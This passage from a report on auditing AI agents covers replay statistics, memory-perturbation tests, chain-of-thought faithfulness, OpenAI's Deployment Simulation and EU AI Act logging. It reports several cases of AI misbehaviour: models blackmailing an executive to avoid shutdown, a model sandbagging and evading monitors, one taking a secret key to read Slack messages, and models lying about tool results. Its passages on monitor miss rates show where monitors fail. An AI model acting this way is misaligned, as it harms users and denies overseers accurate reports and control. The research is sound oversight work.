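Suppose the company updates the harness to show the model when the supplier's account last changed. It then runs Thursday's input 20 times on an ordinary server, and the agent holds the payment every time. The agent could still pay on some future run. If its chance of paying were 5% per run, it would hold the payment 20 times in a row 36% of the time.

If the chance of a deviation is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

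p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this formula to the 200 such emails a year assumed earlier.

| Identical runs | Highest deviation rate still plausible | Wrong payments per 200 emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 126 |
| 8 | 31% | 62 |
| 20 | 14% | 28 |
| 100 | 3% | 6 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. With many runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The first two rows match the three and eight runs per case in Khatchadourian's study. Even when all three runs of a case agreed, the model might still decide that case differently more than half the time.

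The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty runs on a server set up to give identical outputs are effectively one trial, and 20 runs within the same minute may share similar batch sizes. The limit also applies only to the input and model version tested. A fraudulent email with different wording could have a much higher failure rate, so an auditor with money for 300 runs might learn more from running 15 different emails 20 times each.

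### Changing one thing in an agent's memory

When an agent learns from experience, its decisions may depend on its stored history. Suppose a debugging agent's memory lists patch A with a score of 0.9, followed by patch B with a score of 0.1, and the agent picks A. It may have picked A because of its score, its name or its position in the list, and the record is consistent with all three explanations.

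*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates such explanations by changing the history in four ways. *Outcome reassignment* swaps the scores between the actions. *Pair transport* moves each action and its score together to a new position. *Consistent renaming* gives the actions new names in both the history and the list of options, so nothing important changes. *Key-slot reassignment* leaves the scores in place and moves the names, which changes each action's score and position.

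| History shown to the agent | Agent that follows scores | Agent that takes the first entry | Agent that prefers the name "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Outcome reassignment: A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Pair transport: B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | B | A |
| Consistent renaming: A becomes P, B becomes Q | P, the former A | P, the former A | Unclear, as no option has the name "A" |
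| Key-slot reassignment: B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | B | A |

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these differences. Xu and colleagues trained pairs of *memory writers*, the components that turn an agent's records into stored state. Both writers in a pair learned to pick the action with the highest total score. One added up the scores for each action, while the other was a small neural network that read the records one after another. In all five pairs, the two writers made the same choices as each other when given the original histories or no history. After pair transport, the adding writer's choices stayed the same, but the neural network changed between 54% and 80% of its choices. The network had come to depend on the order of the records, even though the order didn't affect the right answer.

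The researchers then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra had to choose among four ways of sampling data for a classification task, based on 24 past results. Swapping the scores between past results changed 81% of its decisions, while moving actions together with their scores changed none. In the original and score-swapped histories, it always chose the action with the highest average score. This is strong evidence that Astra used the scores in this task. But the task had only four options with clear numerical results, and a change that had no effect with these histories might have an effect with others.

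Order can also matter because of how the memory software works. Xu and colleagues tested a memory with 16 slots that dropped its oldest entries when full. Loading the same records in a different order left different entries in memory and changed what the agent retrieved in all 192 test cases. An auditor who rebuilds an agent's memory from a backup must therefore load the records in their original order, or the replay will test an agent with different memories.

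### Separating an effect from ordinary variation

A model's decisions vary between identical runs, so a different decision after a change does not prove that the change caused the difference. In another experiment, Astra received eight past results, ran three experiments of its own and then submitted a final design. Two runs with exactly the same history still began with different experiments in 31% of tasks and ended with different submissions in 19%.

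Xu and colleagues correct for this by running each version of the history twice. They measure how often runs with different histories disagree, then subtract the average disagreement between runs with the same history. The results below are for the first experiment that Astra chose.

| Change to the history | Disagreement with the original-history runs | Disagreement expected without any effect | Remaining effect |
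|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reassignment | 99% | 28% | 71 points |
| Pair transport | 29% | 26% | 3 points |
| Consistent renaming | 32% | 36% | −4 points |

An auditor who ran each version only once would find that moving the records changed 29% of first choices, and might wrongly attribute this to the records' order. Small differences in the invoice case could be misread in the same way. If the agent pays in 19 of 20 runs before a change and in 16 of 20 afterwards, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

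Swapping the scores also made the final designs worse. Their average score on data that Astra had not seen fell from 0.618 to 0.359, even though all three of its new experiments had returned true results. With the same false history, a simple program that tried three designs at random and submitted the one with the best displayed score averaged 0.443. New evidence did not reliably correct the false stored scores, so an auditor who finds a wrong entry should also examine decisions that the agent made long after storing it.

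A code-debugging agent recovered more often. For each of 24 bugs, it had 12 possible patches and the results of four earlier attempts, and it could run three tests before submitting a patch. Swapping the earlier scores changed the patch it tested first in 60% of comparisons but its final patch in only 17%. The share of hidden tests that its patches passed fell from 100% to 87.5%. With so few bugs, the 95% interval for that fall runs from 0 to 29 percentage points. Moving intact records or renaming the patches did not change any final submission.

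An auditor can also change something the system should never have seen. In *CascadeLedger*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study systems that try a cheap model first and pass harder questions to an expensive one. Their test keeps the visible history and the random seed fixed and changes only hidden information, such as the correct answer. If the system acts differently, it must have had access to that information, even if the log shows no such access. Combined with checks on the log itself, the test caught 99.8% of planted cases of unlogged access and raised no false alarms on sound runs. It can therefore expose some actions that the recording software missed, which a hash chain cannot do.

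### Testing a stated reason

On Thursday, the model's chain of thought gave "on file and confirmed" as the reason to pay. This implies that the agent would have held the payment if the supplier file had marked the new account as unconfirmed. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, generalizes this idea into a test in which the tester changes the factor that the chain of thought called decisive and runs the model on the altered input. The reasoning counts as faithful only if the model's behaviour on both inputs matches what the reasoning implies.

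The sentence about the telephone call might also be enough to trigger the payment, so the auditor needs to test all four combinations. The results might look like this.

| Supplier file | Sentence about the telephone call | Payments in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Present | 19 |
| New account marked unconfirmed | Present | 18 |
| As recorded | Deleted | 17 |
| New account marked unconfirmed | Deleted | 1 |

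In this invented result, changing either item alone made almost no difference, but changing both nearly stopped the payments. Each item was enough by itself, so the stated reason was real but incomplete. The test took 80 runs. A third suspect item would double the combinations to eight and the runs to 160, so the auditor has to choose carefully which items to test.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies counterfactual tests to ordinary prompts with no planted clues. In one example, a model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and explained the choice by saying the show "was a big hit", but the show's fame had not driven the choice. The tests also revealed cases in which the chain of thought contained no false reason but left out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

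### Rerunning the reasoning itself

Changing the input doesn't show which steps in the reasoning mattered. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. If the outcomes change when the sentence is gone, it probably influenced the decision.

They applied this to a well-known test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will shut it down that afternoon and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Someone reading one transcript would naturally take this as the motive.

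Macar and colleagues examined 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models. Deleting a sentence once was often not enough, because the model might express the same idea later, so they repeated the deletion until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the threatening email had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the survival statements were probably justifications rather than causes, but add that the models might still have been protecting themselves in ways that did not appear in the text.

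The choice of replacement text can distort the result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model's reasoning had little effect. When they instead let the model generate alternatives at that point and kept those with the intended meaning, some reduced blackmail by up to 100%. An auditor who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the idea was irrelevant.

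Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning determines the answer. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then added increasingly long portions of each to the same question without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often comes before it reconsiders, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

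A similar effect appeared in hiring decisions. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under names typical of Black or white women or men. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions, but certain arguments, such as that the candidate was overqualified, made the model more likely to reject the candidate, and the arguments it used varied with the name. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The bias was visible only across hundreds of runs for each résumé and name, not in any single chain of thought.

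This takes a lot of compute, and Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. The method also requires the full chain of thought and the ability to restart the model partway through it. If a provider hides the reasoning, an auditor can change the input but cannot run this test.

### How often the reasoning mentions what mattered

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by adding a hint that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These ranges do not overlap, so an auditor cannot use either to assume a rate for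 a particular agent. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A model that reliably mentions a professor's hint might fail to mention the telephone sentence in an invoice email.

Newer models' chains of thought may also reveal less. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks.

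OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and found Astra less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security rules. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card as reporting that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

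OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that go beyond reading their chain of thought, and counterfactual replay is one candidate.

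## OpenAI's replay of past conversations to predict a new model's faults

Counterfactual replay can change the model instead of the input. Before releasing a new model, a developer can take conversations people had with its current model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often that reply is bad. OpenAI calls this *Deployment Simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

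The method forecasts rates and doesn't explain any single past decision. Before replacing the model behind its payment agent, the manufacturer could run the candidate model on 10,000 past invoice emails. If the candidate paid a recently changed account without a phone call in 12 of them, the manufacturer could expect about 12 such payments per 10,000 similar emails. It would still not know why the old model sent 48,000 euros to a stranger on Thursday, because the method discards the old model's reply.

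### From recorded conversations to a forecast

OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and removes the old model's reply and everything after it. The candidate model then writes a new reply to the prefix.

An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. OpenAI adds any that the auditor finds and sets a fixed grading prompt for each kind. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking in these tests, reads every new reply and marks the faults. The share of replies it marks is the forecast. After the release, the same grader reads real replies from the new model, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the actual share.

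Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or chose because they were difficult. They can show how a model behaves in difficult cases, but a 20% failure rate on such prompts does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the fault. Developers can estimate that frequency from a random sample of real conversations, as long as people use the new model in much the same way as the old one.

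Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates may not hold for those uses.

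The graders looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work.

### When OpenAI fixed its predictions

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered a revised set on 20 April. They first examined the real usage data, from 12 to 26 March, on 21 April, so they made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcomes. However, OpenAI did not have the revised forecasts when it released the model.

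After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their work. They had miscalculated one of the rival forecasts and had entered an earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was. The results below include the corrections.

### One forecast worked through

In real use, graders marked 17.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies as hateful. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, graders marked 25.1 of every 100,000 replies as hateful, and OpenAI used this rate as its forecast for GPT-5.4. After GPT-5.4's release, the observed rate was 39.0 per 100,000.

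The researchers measure the error as a ratio, with the larger rate on top:

error = max(predicted ÷ observed, observed ÷ predicted)

For hate, this error is 39.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 1.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of twice or half the true rate scores 2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 gives an error of 2.2, so the simulation did better here. It predicted a rise but underestimated its size.

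Other forecasts from the same test varied widely. The rates below are per 100,000 replies, and the error columns follow from them.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
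| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The GPT-5.2 rates in the table include a small adjustment that prevents division by zero, so hate appears as 17.9 instead of 17.8.

### Accuracy against simpler forecasts

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Whether that is good depends on how well a method that uses fewer resources would have done.

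OpenAI already tested new models on *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover nine kinds of harmful content. Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

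Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any test prompts, so the comparison predicted no change. The simulation's only miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. When the researchers also included small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

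The simulation did less well against the assumption that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The researchers report no support for their main hypothesis. The published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods.

The simulation did better where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and was more accurate than last year's rates in eight of those 11 categories. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But the developer learns which categories these are only after the release, so it can't use the simulation for them and last year's rates for the rest. Before the release, a large predicted change could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

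### Errors from the simulation itself

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. Apart from random variation between runs, the fault rates should then match those in real use. Any larger gap must come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same.

This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the gap came mainly from software that generated replies differently from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. Before testing a new model, the auditor in the invoice case can do the same check by rerunning the old one to see whether it still behaves as it did.

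Changes in what people asked had a smaller effect, but fault rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models. The researchers therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

OpenAI has since changed the simulation, so the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts can no longer be compared fairly with that model's real rates, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When OpenAI used the new simulation to rerun GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures measure how faithful the simulation is, and a forecast for a new model could be less accurate.

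### Calculator hacking and faults too rare to find

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The fault appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated auditor on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and the auditor found the fault. They conclude that the audit would have caught it before the actual release.

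Replaying old conversations could reveal this fault even though the old model had not committed it, because GPT-5.1 wrote new replies and made new tool calls. But this is a single case, tested in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. The researchers call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that a simulation can reveal a kind of fault but give a very inaccurate estimate of how often it occurs.

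OpenAI estimates that the method can measure known faults that occur as rarely as about once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown fault takes more examples. In the GPT-5.4 test, the researchers assumed that the auditor would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A fault would have to average about 20 appearances in a sample of that size to be almost certain of appearing at least ten times, which is a rate of about one in 35,000 conversations.

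Replay can easily miss rarer faults. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including even one case. OpenAI suggests sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, but this works only if old conversations contain the conditions that trigger the failure. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

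### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers one request. As with a forked run, replaying its work with live tools could do real damage, and stored tool responses don't cover calls that only the new model makes.

OpenAI instead has another language model write the tool responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 did it again, and GPT-5.4 also played the part of the tools. The simulator had four aids:

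- the original run, so that it could return the stored result for an identical call and reproduce failures such as a network outage
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same piece of work and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against a judge based on the same model. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated version 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra.

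A simulated tool response can convince a judge and still be wrong. For example, a simulated bank might reply "completed" to the 48,000-euro transfer when the real bank would have blocked it. Comparing fault rates with simulated and real tools is a more direct test. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misaligned behaviour were only just within the margin of error of those with real tools.

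In a later forecast, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions of this severity or worse, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though the total fell by 53%. Some of that fall may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material.

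### How often models recognised a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues therefore gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or part of an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of ordinary tests, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

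The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought for signs that it was thinking about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and between 0.8% and 76% of ordinary tests. These results cover only what the model wrote down, but the similar rates in real and simulated conversations are strong evidence that replay removes most of the usual clues that a chat is a test.

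The evidence is weaker for coding agents. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI found reasoning about being evaluated in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than from flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model wrote about an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This exclusion would not remove tasks in which a model recognised the simulation without writing about it.

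### Where the replay stops

Deployment Simulation usually generates only one new reply. If the candidate model answered an invoice email with "Has anyone phoned the supplier?", the replay would end there, because the employee's next message in the record was a response to what the old model did. The replay therefore can't show whether the question would have prevented the fraud or whether the employee would have answered "Yes, go ahead" without checking.

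In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring for faults that can appear in a single reply, such as hateful text, but less so for an agent whose early actions change what it later has to deal with, as Monday's change to the supplier file did. Old conversations also lack requests that people will make only once a new model or tool makes them possible.

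Every forecast also depends on the grading models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. The monitor's miss rate was 2.4% on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severe and 31% on 63 borderline cases. To imitate an unknown kind of fault, OpenAI removed the description of a known one from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. OpenAI's staff mainly read transcripts with the two highest ratings, so the monitor could flag a new kind of fault without anyone reading the transcript.

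OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, and it suspects that this also caused some false alarms, in which the grader marked replies as containing fabricated facts when they did not.

### Private conversations and outside auditors

Outside auditors cannot repeat OpenAI's main test, because the conversations are private. OpenAI publishes overall rates, but nobody outside the company can draw another sample or read the replies behind a forecast. Removing names does not fully protect users' privacy, since people may describe their health, work or relationships in ways that others could recognise.

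An auditor can use public conversations instead. WildChat contains one million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on these replies had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would have the lower fault rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

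Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. But individual forecasts could be far off, with the range containing 95% of them extending to errors of about 11. For six kinds of fault related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-based work in which agents make their most consequential decisions.

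Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour in WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for some faults. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone may give the grader no sign that the model was uncertain.

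Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge them. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

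OpenAI could measure the errors in forecasts from WildChat only because it had the real rates for its own models. An auditor who runs the same test on another company's model cannot check the forecast unless that company measures the rates in its private conversations and publishes them. Sheahan and Carroll therefore ask AI developers to test public datasets against their private data. They also call for newer public datasets that include long tasks with tools.

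## What the law requires to be recorded

OpenAI could replay its users' conversations because it had chosen to store them. For some AI systems, European law will soon require part of that storage. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether a person should get credit. An agent that pays a manufacturer's invoices would probably not qualify, since the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary bookkeeping. Treating it as high-risk anyway helps show how much of a decision record the law requires.

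### Article 12 and its three purposes

The rule on recording is short, and the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives it in full. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
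- helping the *provider*, the company that developed the system or had it developed, to monitor it after release
- helping the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

In Article 12, "risk" has the narrow meaning given in Article 79, which covers risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company's loss of 48,000 euros is not obviously covered.

Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in camera footage. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

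A log that held only the items on this longer list would still not let an auditor measure how often the software fails to recognise a suspect, because the list includes an image only if the search found a match. The auditor could study false alarms, since the provider must have made it possible to log the image when the software wrongly matches a passer-by to a suspect, and the auditor can then run the search again.

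### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and other articles require companies to keep those records. According to Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19*, providers must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a matching duty for deployers in paragraph 6. The period must also suit the system's purpose, but other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different one. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

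Six months would be enough for the invoice case, because the supplier complained after three weeks. It might not be enough for a fraud that is discovered in the annual accounts, or for a decision that relied on a note the agent had saved a year earlier.

Both duties apply only to logs "under their control". The manufacturer may hold the harness's log while the developer of the underlying model holds the only copy of the chain of thought. If that developer is only a supplier, neither duty clearly covers its records. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but that agreement only has to cover what the Act itself requires.

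### Postponed dates and an unfinished standard

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. The regulation's main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late.

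The Act will cover a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether the Act covers an agent already on the market will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant design change.

Two of the missing standards cover logging in AI systems: ISO/IEC 24970, which is international, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was finished, though the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The European standard matters more in law because, once the EU has accepted it, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts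 of the Act.

*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention each trigger a log entry. Entries include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Much of the required information is about errors, including their codes and severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps.

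This works better for crashes than for bad decisions. Thursday's payment produced no error code and needed no retry, so the software treated it as a success. The draft also offers a sample data structure but doesn't require a particular format, so two companies could both follow it and keep logs that differ greatly in how useful they are to an auditor.

### The invoice payment under Article 12

The table goes through the eight parts of the decision record for the 48,000-euro payment, supposing that the agent were high-risk.

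| Part of the record | What Article 12 demands |
|---|---|
| Input | Open. Only biometric systems have an express rule, and it covers only inputs that led to a match |
| Retrieved documents | Open. A biometric log must identify the database it used, but Article 12 does not require a copy of its contents |
| Instructions | Open, unless a change to them amounts to a substantial modification |
| Model and software versions | Partly covered, because the log must help to identify substantial modifications |
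| Reasoning | No mention |
| Tool calls and results | Open, though it is hard to see how a deployer could monitor a payment agent without a log of its payments |
| Approval | Open. Only biometric systems must record who verified a result |
| Effect | Open. The bank's own records are outside the AI system |

The Act therefore clearly requires automatic logging, but it lists none of these eight items for an ordinary high-risk system. The case for logging is strongest for the versions and the payment itself. A provider could argue that a list of payments, with times and version numbers, meets the rule. A regulator could answer that such a list falls short of the traceability Article 12 requires, which must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". No court has yet had to decide between these readings, because the duty does not apply.

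Engineers tend to read the article broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* reads it as calling for a log of each use of the model with its accompanying data, and identifiers for the datasets and for the process that produced the model. This would give an auditor a good start. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. In the invoice case, such a log would show that nobody phoned the supplier, but not whether anyone at the company thought the call was their job.

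A log can comply with the law without being replayable. Article 12 does not expressly require logs to contain the responses or the complete input that replay depends on, and no rule on logs requires a developer to keep an old model available. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the article, which could close part of this gap. The 2026 amendments added "Agentic AI" to a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but did not change the wording of Article 12.

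### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them. The person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the electricity supply, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

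The Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. The Omnibus did not change that date because it postponed only the part of the Act that contains the high-risk classification and the duties on providers and deployers. The right now formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the right before then.

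BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. That is difficult without a good record, because an explanation written months later may not describe the actual decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

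The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

The Court also suggested that a company might explain a decision by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work this out through counterfactual replay. If it uses a fixed scoring formula, it can change the person's income, for example, and recalculate the score. If it uses a language model, it would need to run the recorded input repeatedly with that change. The ruling does not require companies to keep a replayable record, but a company without one may struggle to give this kind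 of explanation truthfully.

### What cars record

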